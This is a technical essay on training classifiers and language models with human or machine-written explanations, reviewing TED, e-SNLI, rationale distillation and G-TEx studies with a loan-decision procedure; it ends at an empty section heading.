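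Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, tested how TED copes when some of these assumptions are strained. They had no reasons written by people, so they used rules to generate both the decisions and the reasons. For credit, they took FICO's home-equity data and had an algorithm learn two rules for approval, whose thresholds they rounded to look more human:

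- The applicant uses at most 60% of their revolving credit, has paid on time on more than 85% of their credit agreements, has accounts that are on average more than four years old, and has had no late payments in the past year.
- The applicant uses at most 40% of their revolving credit and has made no credit inquiries for two years.

For staff retention, one of the researchers, a manager with 17 years' experience, wrote 26 rules about why employees might leave, with some help from the same algorithm. The team applied these rules to the records of 9,999 employees, so the results, as in the first TED experiments, measure how well a classifier recovers rules rather than how well it learns from people. The experiments used the form of TED that treats each pair of label and reason as one class.

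### Reasons that fit on a list

In the original TED paper, Hind and colleagues warn that people who write reasons freely will produce duplicates such as "insufficient salary" and "salary too low". The classifier then has to separate two classes that mean the same thing.

Even without duplicates, a long list of reasons can be hard to learn. The credit data in the 2020 study started with nine reasons, two for approvals and seven for refusals. Hind and colleagues expanded the list to more than 30 by reporting more of the conditions an applicant had failed, so that "high debt" might become "high debt and too many late payments". Random forests still got almost 100% of the labels and reasons right. Logistic regression also performed about as well as before, and learning the reasons raised its label accuracy by up to 3.2 points.

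LightGBM, a popular algorithm for boosted trees, was unstable with long lists. In some cases, its label accuracy was 40 points lower than when it learned the labels alone. Support vector machines were unstable too, and the average reason accuracy of these two algorithms sometimes fell to about 50%. LightGBM's failure may be due more to its settings than to boosting, because the automatic search adjusted only one of them, the minimum number of instances at an endpoint. A lender should always train the same algorithm on labels alone as well, to check that learning the reasons has not made the decisions worse.

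People can apply a well-defined list consistently. The evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *LiTEx* (2025) presents a list of eight types of reasoning for sorting the explanations that annotators write. "Absence of mention", for instance, covers explanations which point out that the first sentence leaves something open. Two trained people sorted 201 explanations independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.862. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

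kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 90% of cases and chance alone would produce 30%, kappa is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. But these two people were sorting explanations that others had already written, so their agreement does not mean that two officers would give the same reason for the same refusal.

A lender can get a usable list by first letting officers write freely, then grouping what they write. The list also needs an "other" option with space for text. If officers choose "other" often, the list lacks something they consider important.

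### One right reason for each decision

The credit rules gave one right reason for each decision only because Hind, Wei and Zhang had fixed an order of precedence. In the version with nine reasons, an applicant who uses 80% of their revolving credit gets the reason "high debt", even if they have also missed many payments. Without that order, one loan officer might mention the debt and another the missed payments, and both would be right.

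In natural language inference, explanations for the same label often rely on different types of reasoning. *LiTEx* examined 1,002 pairs of sentences, each with three explanations for the same label. For 613 pairs (61%), the explanations used more than one type of reasoning. In one example, one annotator argued that people don't usually wear a sweatshirt with a tank top, and another argued that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

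In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same list to two datasets in which annotators chose the labels and explained their own choices. Even when all four annotators chose the same label, two of them used the same type of reasoning only 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. The link was stronger in the other direction, since annotators who reasoned the same way usually chose the same label.

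Disagreement between officers limits how accurately any model can predict their reasons. Suppose 70% of officers would refuse an applicant because of debt and 30% because of salary. Two officers then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the best possible model matches an officer's reason 70% of the time. With this much disagreement, a lender can't expect even an excellent model to reach the 99% accuracy seen on the rule-made data.

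Hind, Wei and Zhang simulated disagreement in two ways. One was to blur the thresholds, because officers may have different ideas of what counts as high debt. For the threshold of 60%, the probability that an applicant's debt counts as no higher than "medium" is

logistic((60 − x) / (τ × s))

where x is the percentage of revolving credit in use, s is the standard deviation of that percentage among applicants, and τ sets the amount of noise. If s is 30 and τ is 0.3, an applicant at 63% falls below "high" 42% of the time, and one at 90% only 3% of the time. The other kind of noise moves a category to a neighbouring one with a fixed probability, as if an officer had misread "medium" as "high".

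With only nine reasons to learn, random forests and LightGBM came very close to the accuracy of someone who knows the original rules, which is roughly the best any model can do with noisy data. Logistic regression did worse, but its accuracy declined gradually.

The simulated officers' noise, though, is drawn separately for each application, so it tends to average out over thousands of applications, whereas real annotators differ in stable ways. One of the annotators that Hong and colleagues tracked relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats each annotator's way of explaining as something for a model to learn. If the officers in one branch habitually cite salary and those in another cite debt, a TED model may learn to predict the reason from features that identify the branch.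 Two applicants with the same finances would then get different reasons, even if the model had more training data.

Some disagreement is also plain error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in what annotators believe is the right answer from inconsistency in how they express that belief. A lender can estimate the two separately by having officers review some of their old applications again without seeing their earlier answers. An officer who gives a different reason the second time is inconsistent, while two officers who each repeat their own differing reasons have a real difference of opinion.

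The lender could settle real differences between officers with an agreed order of precedence, as the credit rules did, but that order then becomes part of what the explanation means. It could also keep every officer's reason and train on the share of officers who gave each one, as Mittmann and colleagues did with pathologists. Or it could let officers select several reasons. If each combination were a class, the list would soon be too long, because five conditions can fail in 31 combinations. A model with a separate yes-or-no output for each condition needs only five outputs.

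### A reason that fits the label

TED assumes that nobody refuses an application and then gives a reason for approving it. The simulated noise in the 2020 study never violates this assumption, because the rules derive both the decision and the reason from the same altered features. People sometimes violate it. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to copy two or three sentences in support. One worker judged a page "definitely not relevant" for someone who wanted to adopt a dog, then quoted its statement that the dogs listed there all needed a new home.

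That contradiction was useful because the next worker noticed it and corrected the label. McDonnell and colleagues tested this kind of review systematically and report that reviewers who saw the original label and quotation corrected 82% of the wrong labels without introducing new errors. These figures imply a final accuracy of 96%, which was reached with four reviewers. With one reviewer, and ties settled as "not relevant", accuracy was 85%, compared with 80% for a single worker who gave a quotation.

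Other mismatches arise without any mistake, because the same evidence can support different labels. Two of Hong and colleagues' annotators noted that a text did not say whether an author's hunches were realistic, but one concluded that the text left the question open and the other that it contradicted the claim. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked annotators to label film reviews as positive or negative and to highlight the passages that supported their label. Four passages that one annotator highlighted as praise overlapped with ones that another highlighted as criticism, including a remark that a film comes together despite its numerous flaws. Similarly, "changed jobs recently" could support either approving or refusing a loan, depending on whether the new job is better paid.

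The first TED experiment on loans automatically changed labels to fit the reasons. When the reasons come from people, a lender should not do this, because either the label or the reason may be wrong. It seems better for the entry form to list every reason and ask the officer to check when the label and reason do not match. If the form showed only the reasons that go with the chosen label, an officer who clicked "refuse" by mistake might pick the nearest refusal reason.

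### Reasons added after the decision

An existing archive usually has labels but no reasons for them. Hind and colleagues note that whoever chose a label may no longer be available or may not remember why. Psychologists have also found that people forget and make up a substantial amount when they describe their thinking after finishing a task.

Adding explanations is even harder when an archive is labelled by outcome, because the labels don't record a decision that someone could remember making. Hind and colleagues give the example of asking someone to explain, from a loan application, why the borrower later defaulted. The borrower may have lost a job or fallen ill a year after the loan, and the application cannot contain this. An annotator who has to give a reason will probably choose whatever looks riskiest in the file. If the same feature appears in many files of borrowers who repaid,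 the model will learn an explanation for defaults that fits many repaid loans equally well.

Knowing the outcome can distort the reasons even when the file does contain relevant evidence, as the dermatologists' "melanoma simulator" showed.

The evidence in the file may also have changed since the decision. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had the same five people judge a claim twice, first from the caption of a photograph and later from the photograph itself. They then compared 850 pairs of explanations, all for claims on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 pairs the person kept both the label and the reason, and in 157 they kept the label but changed the reason, so about 40% of the unchanged labels had a new reason. A loan officer who reopens an old refusal and finds newer bank statements in the file may also stand by the decision but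 give a new reason, and the archive would then record a reason that played no part in the refusal.

The simplest solution is to collect reasons only for new decisions. A lender that has to annotate old decisions should show officers each file as it was on the day of the decision, hide the outcome, and ask them to decide again before they explain. If the new decision differs from the old one, the lender should record the reason with the new decision. TED is probably the wrong tool for outcome labels. The lender can predict repayment with one model and officers' decisions and reasons with another, as long as it does not present an officer's reason as the cause of a default.

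### Annotators who know their own grounds

An honest officer may still be wrong about a reason recorded immediately. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their best-known study, described in *Stranger than Fiction*, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. Position strongly influenced the choice, and shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost pair, but they did not mention position when asked for their reasons.

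A joint model trained on these shoppers' choices and explanations would learn to predict the choice from the position but give some other reason for it. Its reasons could match the shoppers' perfectly and still be wrong about what led to both the model's predictions and the shoppers' choices.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined which processes people cannot report, and that researchers should instead study when people can report them. Nisbett and Wilson's claim was narrower than many later readers assumed. According to *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, they accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and mainly doubted people's accounts of what caused their behavior. To explain causes, people fall back on general theories about why anyone would act that way, and they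 are most likely to be wrong when the real influence is subtle, surprising or distant in time. So an officer's report of having looked at an applicant's bank statements is probably more reliable than the officer's report of whether those statements decided the matter.

More recent experiments suggest that people have some insight into the kind of choice that loan officers make. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people said they gave to each attribute of the options with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights. But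 the experiments were controlled and showed participants every attribute, which left little room for the kind of hidden influence that affected the shoppers.

A lender can make the same comparison. Each officer rates how much income, debt and time in the job matter to their decisions, and an analyst fits a logistic regression to that officer's past decisions. If an officer claims to ignore time in the job but refuses recent starters far more often, the written reasons are probably incomplete. The fitted weights are not conclusive either, because features are correlated and the regression may attribute one feature's effect to another. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests using such comparisons to test whether training people's attention makes their reports more accurate.

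Hind and colleagues expect that asking for reasons may help expose bias, because a biased decision is harder to justify. But the stockings study suggests that people can easily find an acceptable justification for a choice that something else influenced. Most loan applications contain some weakness that could be given as the reason for a rejection, so the lender has to look for bias in the decisions themselves.

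### Words that the reader understands

The original TED paper also argues that explanations are certain to match the reader's way of thinking because an expert in the field wrote them. That holds for readers who are experts themselves, but a refused applicant may not know what "revolving credit" is.

The staff-retention data had three levels of detail, with 8, 16 or 26 reasons for leaving, so that a company could choose how much to tell. "Promotion lag" was a single reason at the first level and split into three at the next, for employees in parts of the company with high, medium or low turnover. Hind, Wei and Zhang see it as an advantage that such a concept can be defined differently for different positions and departments. As a result, two employees who were last promoted at the same time may receive different explanations, and a reader can't tell why from the wording alone.

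Hind and colleagues suggest writing several versions of each reason, for example one for first-time borrowers and one for loan officers, and choosing between them after the model makes its prediction. The model then needs only one class per reason. The lender should test the versions on readers by asking them what they would change before applying again. The wording has failed if applicants read "too much revolving credit in use" and plan to ask for a higher salary.

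### A reason for every instance

Few lenders could annotate a whole archive. Hind, Wei and Zhang propose filling in the missing reasons with a model:

1. Take the instances that have reasons and separate the approvals from the refusals.
2. Train one classifier on each group to predict the reason from the features.
3. Use these classifiers to give every remaining instance a reason that goes with its label.
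4. Train the joint model on all the instances, treating filled-in reasons like the others.

Hind, Wei and Zhang deleted reasons at random and measured the effect on accuracy. With 10% of the reasons left, accuracy fell only slightly, and with 1% left it fell moderately, except for support vector machines, which were again unstable. In the credit data, 1% is about 79 reasons, each drawn from a list of nine. The researchers suggest that so few were enough because the reasons follow logical rules. A few refusals on either side of 60% are enough to locate a threshold, but learning when an officer finds an application untrustworthy may take far more examples.

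The model can also fill in only reasons that the annotators provided. If "loan information is not trustworthy" is not among the 79 reasons, the model will never fill it in. Reasons deleted at random are also easier to fill in than those missing in practice. Officers may have written reasons mainly for disputed cases, and a classifier trained on those could be wrong about routine ones. A lender could check this by having officers annotate a random sample of the applications that lack reasons and comparing their answers with the filled-in ones.

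When an archive records no reasons for its decisions, existing rules can supply the first ones. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* takes this approach with JOEL ("jointly learned concept-based explanations"), a payment-fraud network. Specialists supervised the creation of about 300 links between an online retailer's fraud rules and a list of concepts. For example, a rule that fires when a customer has tried several different cards in the past week maps to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". A program used these links to annotate 9.3 million transactions. Each transaction can have several concepts, so the network does not have to choose a single reason.

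JOEL resembles a concept bottleneck whose two parts are trained together. It generally did better at detecting fraud than a network with two separate outputs. The best version caught 22.8% of the fraud while wrongly flagging 3% of legitimate transactions. The researchers caution that the network doesn't have to use the concepts' meaning when it makes a decision.

Three fraud analysts then reviewed 1,561 transactions and chose the concepts themselves. JOEL was trained on 1,000 of these reviews and tested on the other 561. The table gives the AUC for six of the twelve concepts. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower one means the network tends to rank transactions in the wrong order.

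| Concept | Tested on rule-made annotations | Tested on analysts' annotations | The same, after learning from analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.850 | 0.291 | 0.712 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.919 | 0.476 | 0.722 |
| Suspicious device | 0.886 | 0.735 | 0.780 |
| High-speed ordering | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.687 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.717 | 0.415 | 0.343 |
| Good customer history | 0.837 | 0.425 | 0.327 |

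The mean over all twelve concepts was 0.845 on the rule-made annotations. On the analysts' annotations, the paper gives a mean of 0.539 before learning from them and 0.613 afterwards, although the twelve scores it lists average 0.533 and 0.597. More than half of this improvement came from the concept "suspicious items". Four concepts remained below 0.5, and three of those were reasons to trust a customer. The old system had few rules for these because it was built to detect fraud.

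JOEL had therefore learned the rules' concepts well but had barely learned the analysts'. The results of the 2020 TED study correspond to the first column of the table, and nobody has measured results like those in the second column for those models. The comparison is not entirely fair to JOEL, because the analysts' own judgments were unreliable. In a small trial, they judged only 60% to 64% of transactions correctly, and the researchers suspect that the analysts understood some concepts differently. A lender in this position can start with rules, but should have people annotate a test set before showing the predicted reasons to anyone.

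### How much extra work it takes

Hind, Wei and Zhang write that giving a reason with a label adds negligible work, and cite Zaidan and colleagues among others. But the times Zaidan and colleagues measured do not support this. Two students and two of the researchers annotated film reviews in three ways, 50 reviews each. The table shows seconds per kilobyte of text.

| Annotator | Label only | Passages only, label given | Label and passages |
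|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15 | 24 | 24 |
| Student 2 | 7 | 32 | 30 |
| Researcher 1 | 9 | 15 | 17 |
| Researcher 2 | 25 | 38 | 61 |

Giving reasons took three of the annotators between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long as labelling alone, and took the fourth 4.5 times as long. Zaidan and colleagues consider this close to a worst case, because annotators highlighted between 5 and 11 passages per review on average. The middle column matters to anyone with an archive of labelled documents, because it shows that the two students took about as long to add reasons to finished labels as to do both tasks from the start, presumably because they had to read the review either way.

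McDonnell and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Experienced crowd workers took 27 seconds to judge a web page and 29 seconds to judge it and copy a supporting quotation. These workers had each completed at least 20 tasks. They made up only 8% of the workers but produced about half of the judgments. On their first few pages, they also took longer when they had to give a quotation. The comparison may understate the extra time that quoting takes, because workers could leave whenever they liked and both tasks paid the same, so those who found quoting slow had good reason to stop.

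Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, suggest that the film study took longer because its annotators had to mark more passages and may have been more thorough. Neither study timed annotators choosing a reason from a list, which is the task TED requires. An officer who knows the list well can probably do this more quickly than copy a quotation, but a lender should measure the time it takes.

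The extra time can improve the labels too. Single crowd workers judged 65% of the pages correctly when they gave only a label and 80% when they also had to support it with quotations, although nobody used the quotations to check their work. Kutlu and colleagues examined the surviving data and found the improvement among both experienced and inexperienced workers. Asking for evidence seems to make people more careful or to discourage those who would otherwise click at random. Loan officers are already accountable for their decisions, so they may improve less.

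In the film study, using the highlighted passages in training also raised the classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each review with a highlighted passage removed, and trained the model to be less certain about each copy than about the original.

If a lender asks for reasons only when officers refuse an application, officers in a hurry could start approving doubtful applications. Kutlu and colleagues decided against asking for reasons for only one label when workers labeled web pages, because workers might then prefer the label that needs no reason. The lender can save time and avoid this problem by asking for reasons on a random sample of applications. If each reason takes two minutes, reasons for 10,000 applications take 333 hours, while reasons for a random 1,000 take 33.

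### A procedure for collecting reasons

A lender could proceed as follows. The sample sizes are only starting points.

1. Use the officers' decisions as labels. Show each application as it stood on the day of the decision, without any information about repayment.
2. Have several officers decide about 200 applications and explain each decision in their own words. Merge the explanations that mean the same thing, and write a definition and an example for each reason that remains. Add "other" and "no clear reason" to the list.
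3. Ask two people to sort the same 200 explanations independently. Calculate kappa, and rewrite or merge the reasons they confuse most often.
4. Build a form that asks for the decision first, then for every reason that counted, with the main one marked. Require reasons for approvals as well as refusals. If a reason and a decision do not match, the form should ask the officer to check them but still allow the entry. It should also record who filled it in.
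5. Collect reasons for a random tenth of new applications, and time the work. Give some of these to three officers, and show some to the same officer again after a few weeks. Look for more examples of any reason that appears fewer than about 20 times.
6. Send all mismatched entries, and a random sample of the others, to a second officer who can see the reasons.
7. Compare the weights each officer reports with the weights that fit their decisions. Check separately whether refusal rates differ between districts or groups with similar finances.
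8. Put a random part of the human-written reasons aside for testing. Only then fill in the missing reasons in the training data, and mark them so that nobody later mistakes them for an officer's.
9. Train the same algorithm with and without reasons and compare the label accuracy. Report the accuracy for each reason next to the rate at which officers agree with one another about it.
10. Write a version of each reason for applicants, and ask some people outside the company what they would do after reading it.

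## Training language models on written explanations

A reason from a fixed list reads the same for everyone who gets it, while a loan officer who writes freely can be more specific, for example "Your debt payments of $1,400 take up almost half your income". Language models can learn to write such free-text explanations because they output text one token at a time. Nobody has to agree on a list of reasons first. The explanations can include details of the case, but they can also get those details wrong, for instance by giving the payments as $1,900.

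Without a list there are no classes to predict, so training uses a loss over words. The model gives a probability to each word the annotator wrote, based on the input and the words before it, and the losses add up:

explanation loss = −log p(word₁) − log p(word₂) − … − log p(wordₘ)

This loss penalises a model for preferring "loans" where the annotator wrote "debts". It may penalise a missing "not" no more heavily, even though leaving it out reverses the meaning.

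### e-SNLI

The best-known dataset of this kind is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds explanations of the labels to a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair is a premise followed by a hypothesis, and 6,325 paid crowd workers wrote the explanations. One premise describes an adult in black who holds a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the worker's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

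Workers saw the correct label from the start, so their explanations justify a given label rather than record how they chose one. They first highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote a one-sentence explanation using at least half of them. The web form rejected explanations that had fewer than three words or copied either sentence in the pair. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three.

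Camburu and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, a type of language model common at the time, to predict the label and then write an explanation. They minimised

α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

The weight α is necessary because an explanation has many words and a label has only one. Their network's average loss per word was about 2.4, so a 12-word explanation had a loss of about 28, while a label predicted with 0.8 confidence has a loss of 0.22. Of the values they tried, α = 0.6 gave the best label accuracy.

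The quality of the resulting explanations is hard to measure because a correct explanation can use different words from the annotator's. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, counts the word sequences that two texts share. The network's explanations scored 22.4 against two human explanations, and a third human explanation scored 22.5, so by this measure the network did about as well as people. But when Camburu and colleagues read the explanations for 80 test pairs that the network had labelled correctly, they found only 35% correct. Researchers who use e-SNLI therefore usually check 50 to 100 explanations by hand, according to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023). With 100 explanations, the standard error can be as large as five percentage points, so small improvements can't be detected.

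### Explaining before or after predicting

The order in which a system produces the label and the explanation determines whether the label can depend on what the explanation says.

| Design | Can the label depend on the written explanation? |
|---|---|
| Explain, then predict from the explanation alone | Yes, the second model sees nothing else |
| Explain, then predict from the input and the explanation | Yes, but the model can ignore it |
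| Predict, then explain | No |
| One output, explanation first | Yes, but the model can ignore it |
| One output, label first | No |
| Two separate outputs from one model | No |

The table describes how a trained system handles a new case. Learning to write explanations can still affect the labels in any design where both tasks share parameters, because it changes those parameters.

The first design gives a lender the most control. A loan officer can correct a false statement in the explanation and see whether the decision changes, much as with a concept bottleneck. The design works only if the explanation contains enough information to determine the label. Explanations in e-SNLI mostly do, because annotators had instructions to make them self-contained, and a network given only the human explanations predicted 96.8% of the labels correctly. But some explanations fit more than one label.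 For example, "a woman is a person" can explain both why "a woman is in the park" implies that a person is in the park and why it contradicts the claim that nobody is there.

For commonsense questions, the explanation alone is often not enough to identify the right answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people want when they eat a hamburger with friends. The human explanation, that this usually indicates a good time, makes little sense without the question. On the first version of CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions with human explanations, a model chose the right answer 84.8% of the time from the explanation and the answer options, and 90.4% when it also saw the question. On the second version, the figures were 68.6% and 80.8%.

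Even in the first design, the decision may not come from the explanation. The model that writes the explanation has to favour a label implicitly, since one explanation can hardly support both "contradiction" and "neutral". The second model may then recover the label from a phrase such as "doesn't mean", regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Most later systems generate the label and then the explanation in a single output. They need only one model, and the explanation can take the chosen label into account. *WT5?!* (2020), which popularised this approach, warns that such a model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Wiegreffe and colleagues add that a large model may learn to predict labels and write explanations well without using the same information for both.

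### Do human explanations improve the labels?

A model that learns reasons might also make better decisions. The table compares label accuracy in the two studies. T5 is a language model from Google, here with 220 million parameters.

| Model and data | Labels only | Label, then explanation | Explanation, then label from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, e-SNLI | 84.0% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
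| T5, e-SNLI | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| T5, CoS-E, first version | 69.2% | 64.8% | 53.5% |
| T5, CoS-E, second version | 61.8% | 55.6% | 45.5% |

Training on explanations made no real difference to label accuracy on e-SNLI and lowered it on CoS-E. Dataset size may be part of the reason, because e-SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs while the CoS-E versions have fewer than 10,000 questions each. The pipelines did worst on every dataset, although the T5 pipeline had twice as many parameters as the single model. A lender who wants the decision to be made from the explanation can expect to lose some accuracy, and possibly a lot if the archive is small.

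Camburu and colleagues also argued for training on explanations because they are harder to guess from superficial clues than labels are. In this dataset, "nobody" in the hypothesis often signals a contradiction. A network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. A model trained on both may still use the clues for its labels. When the researchers tested the explaining network on two other inference datasets without retraining, its label accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points above that of the network trained on labels alone. The explanations transferred badly. On the more varied dataset, the network labelled 57% of the pairs correctly, but in the sample the researchers read, only 2% of the explanations that accompanied correct labels were right. If a lender introduced a new type of loan, its model could similarly make decisions that still look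 reasonable but give explanations that no longer make sense.

### Explanations written by a larger model

Human explanations are expensive, so many researchers now have a large language model write them. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) gave PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, about ten worked examples per task and had it explain the training instances. They then trained the small T5 model on two tasks, predicting the label and writing the explanation, with a marker at the start of the input indicating which one to do. The loss was the same kind of weighted sum as in TED's two-output network. When the model is in use, it can output the label alone, so training it on explanations adds no computation at that stage.

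| Training of the small model | e-SNLI | Harder inference pairs | Commonsense questions | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Explanation and label in one output | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Two separate tasks | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

Training on labels and explanations as separate tasks beat training on labels alone on all four datasets, while training the model to give both in a single output did slightly worse than labels alone on two. Hsieh and colleagues also report that training with explanations on an eighth of the e-SNLI data beat training without them on all of it. That comparison depends on how well they trained the model without explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues had already reached 91.0% on e-SNLI with a T5 model of the same size and no explanations, which is higher than any figure in the e-SNLI column.

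Training on explanations can make a small model more accurate without necessarily teaching it to reason as they do. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested this on three sets of commonsense questions in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. On one set, GPT-2's accuracy was 63.1% when it was trained on labels only, 67.2% with the explanation before the label, and 70.9% with the explanation after it. In the last case, the model chose the label before writing any explanation, so the gain must have come from training.

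They then shuffled the words of each explanation, which produced text such as "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater". Accuracy was still 69.6% when the shuffled text came after the label, but fell to 34.6% when it came before. The pattern was similar for two other small models and on the other datasets. Meaningless filler helped less than real explanations did. Text after the label seems to have helped mostly by teaching the models associations between words in the question, such as "bodybuilder", and relevant words in the explanation, such as "strength". Improved label accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the reasoning in its training explanations.

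### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison is less favourable to explanations. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) used a commercial model to write about 250,000 explanations for 34 Chinese datasets, which cover tasks such as detecting an author's stance. They trained models of several sizes, and the table shows average label accuracy over five types of task.

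| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Explanation, then label | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Label, then explanation | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Separate tasks, one pooled loss | 70.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Separate tasks, separate losses | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Only the last method consistently beat training on labels, and for the two larger models the gain was 0.4 points or less. Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to the length of the explanations. If a label is one token and its explanation is 60 tokens, a loss averaged over all the tokens gives the label 1/61 of the weight. Averaging the two losses separately before adding them gives the label and the explanation equal weight. Camburu and colleagues needed α to correct the same imbalance.

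These results conflict with those of Wadhwa and colleagues, who found that an explanation after the label helped. The tasks may account for the difference. An explanation of a commonsense question supplies knowledge that the question lacks, whereas most of the tasks in the Chinese study only require finding the important part of a text. Shi and colleagues examined cases where writing an explanation first had led a model to the wrong answer, and found that most of the errors came from misreading part of the text and few from faulty logic. Loan decisions that depend on a few clear figures in the application are probably more like these tasks than like commonsense questions.

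Explanations helped more on tasks the models had not trained on. In single runs on unseen stance-detection data, the smallest model reached 51.0% with explanations and 44.5% without, and the model with 7 billion parameters reached 89.4% with explanations and 87.0% without.

Adding labels can help a model more than adding explanations. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026), a small model trained on 8,000 labels scored 0.868 on the main test, while the best model trained with machine-written explanations scored 0.767. The second model had only 2,400 labels and explanations for 778 instances, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. A model trained on the same explanations without the separate labeled instances scored 0.375.

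A lender might still want the explanations for their own sake. *TLRD* (2026) studies language models that make predictions from tables, a task close to a lender's. Models trained only on labels sometimes had competitive accuracy, but they almost completely lost the ability to explain their predictions. When asked for an explanation, they often returned garbled text or just the label.

Some recent systems use explanations in training but never show any to users. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a classifier for toxic messages that is trained on each message together with a large model's explanation of it. In use, the classifier receives only the message. The paper acknowledges this mismatch, which could leave the classifier relying on explanations it no longer receives. Such a system may be more accurate, but it does not explain its decisions to the people they affect.

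A small model trained on machine-written explanations also learns the large model's reasons instead of those of the person who chose the label. In most of these studies, the large model sees the correct label and has to justify it. If a lender did this with its archive, the large model would write a sensible case for every refusal without knowing what the loan officer was thinking. The small model would then learn what usually sounds like a good reason for refusing a loan.

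### G-TEx

A system called G-TEx tries to tie the explanation to the words that influenced the label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, includes it as a chapter, but the work is older. It first appeared as a preprint, *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024). The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict labels only.
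2. Use its attention weights, which control how much information flows between words, to find the words, word pairs or pairs of phrases that seem to matter most for each label.
3. Turn these highlights into a graph that links the highlighted words.
4. Add a layer to the language model that passes information along those links, and train the model to output the label and then an explanation.

The label comes first, so it cannot depend on the explanation. The highlights come from the model in step 1, and the finished model may rely on other words after further training. G-TEx therefore makes it easier for the explanation to mention influential words but doesn't guarantee that it will.

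The tests used e-SNLI and two commonsense datasets. In ComVE, the model picks the statement that makes no sense, and ECQA consists of multiple-choice questions. With a T5 model of about 740 million parameters, ordinary training on labels and explanations gave 84.5% label accuracy on e-SNLI, while the versions of G-TEx gave between 89.1% and 90.0%. But Wiegreffe and colleagues had reached 90.8% on the same task with a T5 model less than a third of the size, so the baseline was weak, possibly because the G-TEx researchers chose the checkpoint by BLEU score instead of label accuracy. On ComVE, the best version raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.4%. The thesis describes the improvement on ECQA as consistent too, but in its results only two of nine T5 versions beat ordinary training there, and the best did so by only 0.7 points.

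To measure faithfulness, the researchers inserted adjectives into the input and counted the cases in which an adjective changed the label but did not appear in the explanation. The table shows results for T5 with the best type of highlight for each dataset.

| Dataset | Failures, all cases: ordinary training | Failures, all cases: G-TEx | Failures where the label changed: ordinary training | Failures where the label changed: G-TEx |
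|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 17.7% | 10.1% | 47.7% | 33.3% |
| ComVE | 69.0% | 57.5% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| ECQA | 24.8% | 21.2% | 49.3% | 43.4% |

The improvement on e-SNLI is substantial. On ComVE, the overall figure fell mainly because the adjectives changed the label less often, in roughly 63% of cases instead of 75%. When the label did change, the explanations were nearly as bad as before. The other two types of highlight led to more failures on ComVE than ordinary training, in about 76% to 77% of all cases. With BART, another language model, every explanation on ECQA failed the test, with or without G-TEx.

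Three doctoral students also rated 100 explanations from each of several T5 models on a scale from 1 to 7. On e-SNLI, overall quality was 6.28 with ordinary training and between 6.06 and 6.37 with G-TEx. On ECQA, it was 5.53 with ordinary training and between 5.20 and 5.63 with G-TEx. Ratings of whether an explanation avoided contradicting the label or the input differed by at most 0.05 on e-SNLI. Agreement among the raters on overall quality was low, averaging 0.29 for e-SNLI and 0.18 for ECQA, where 1 would be perfect. There is little reason in these ratings to think readers would notice a difference between G-TEx and ordinary training.

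### Templates, contradictions and copied errors

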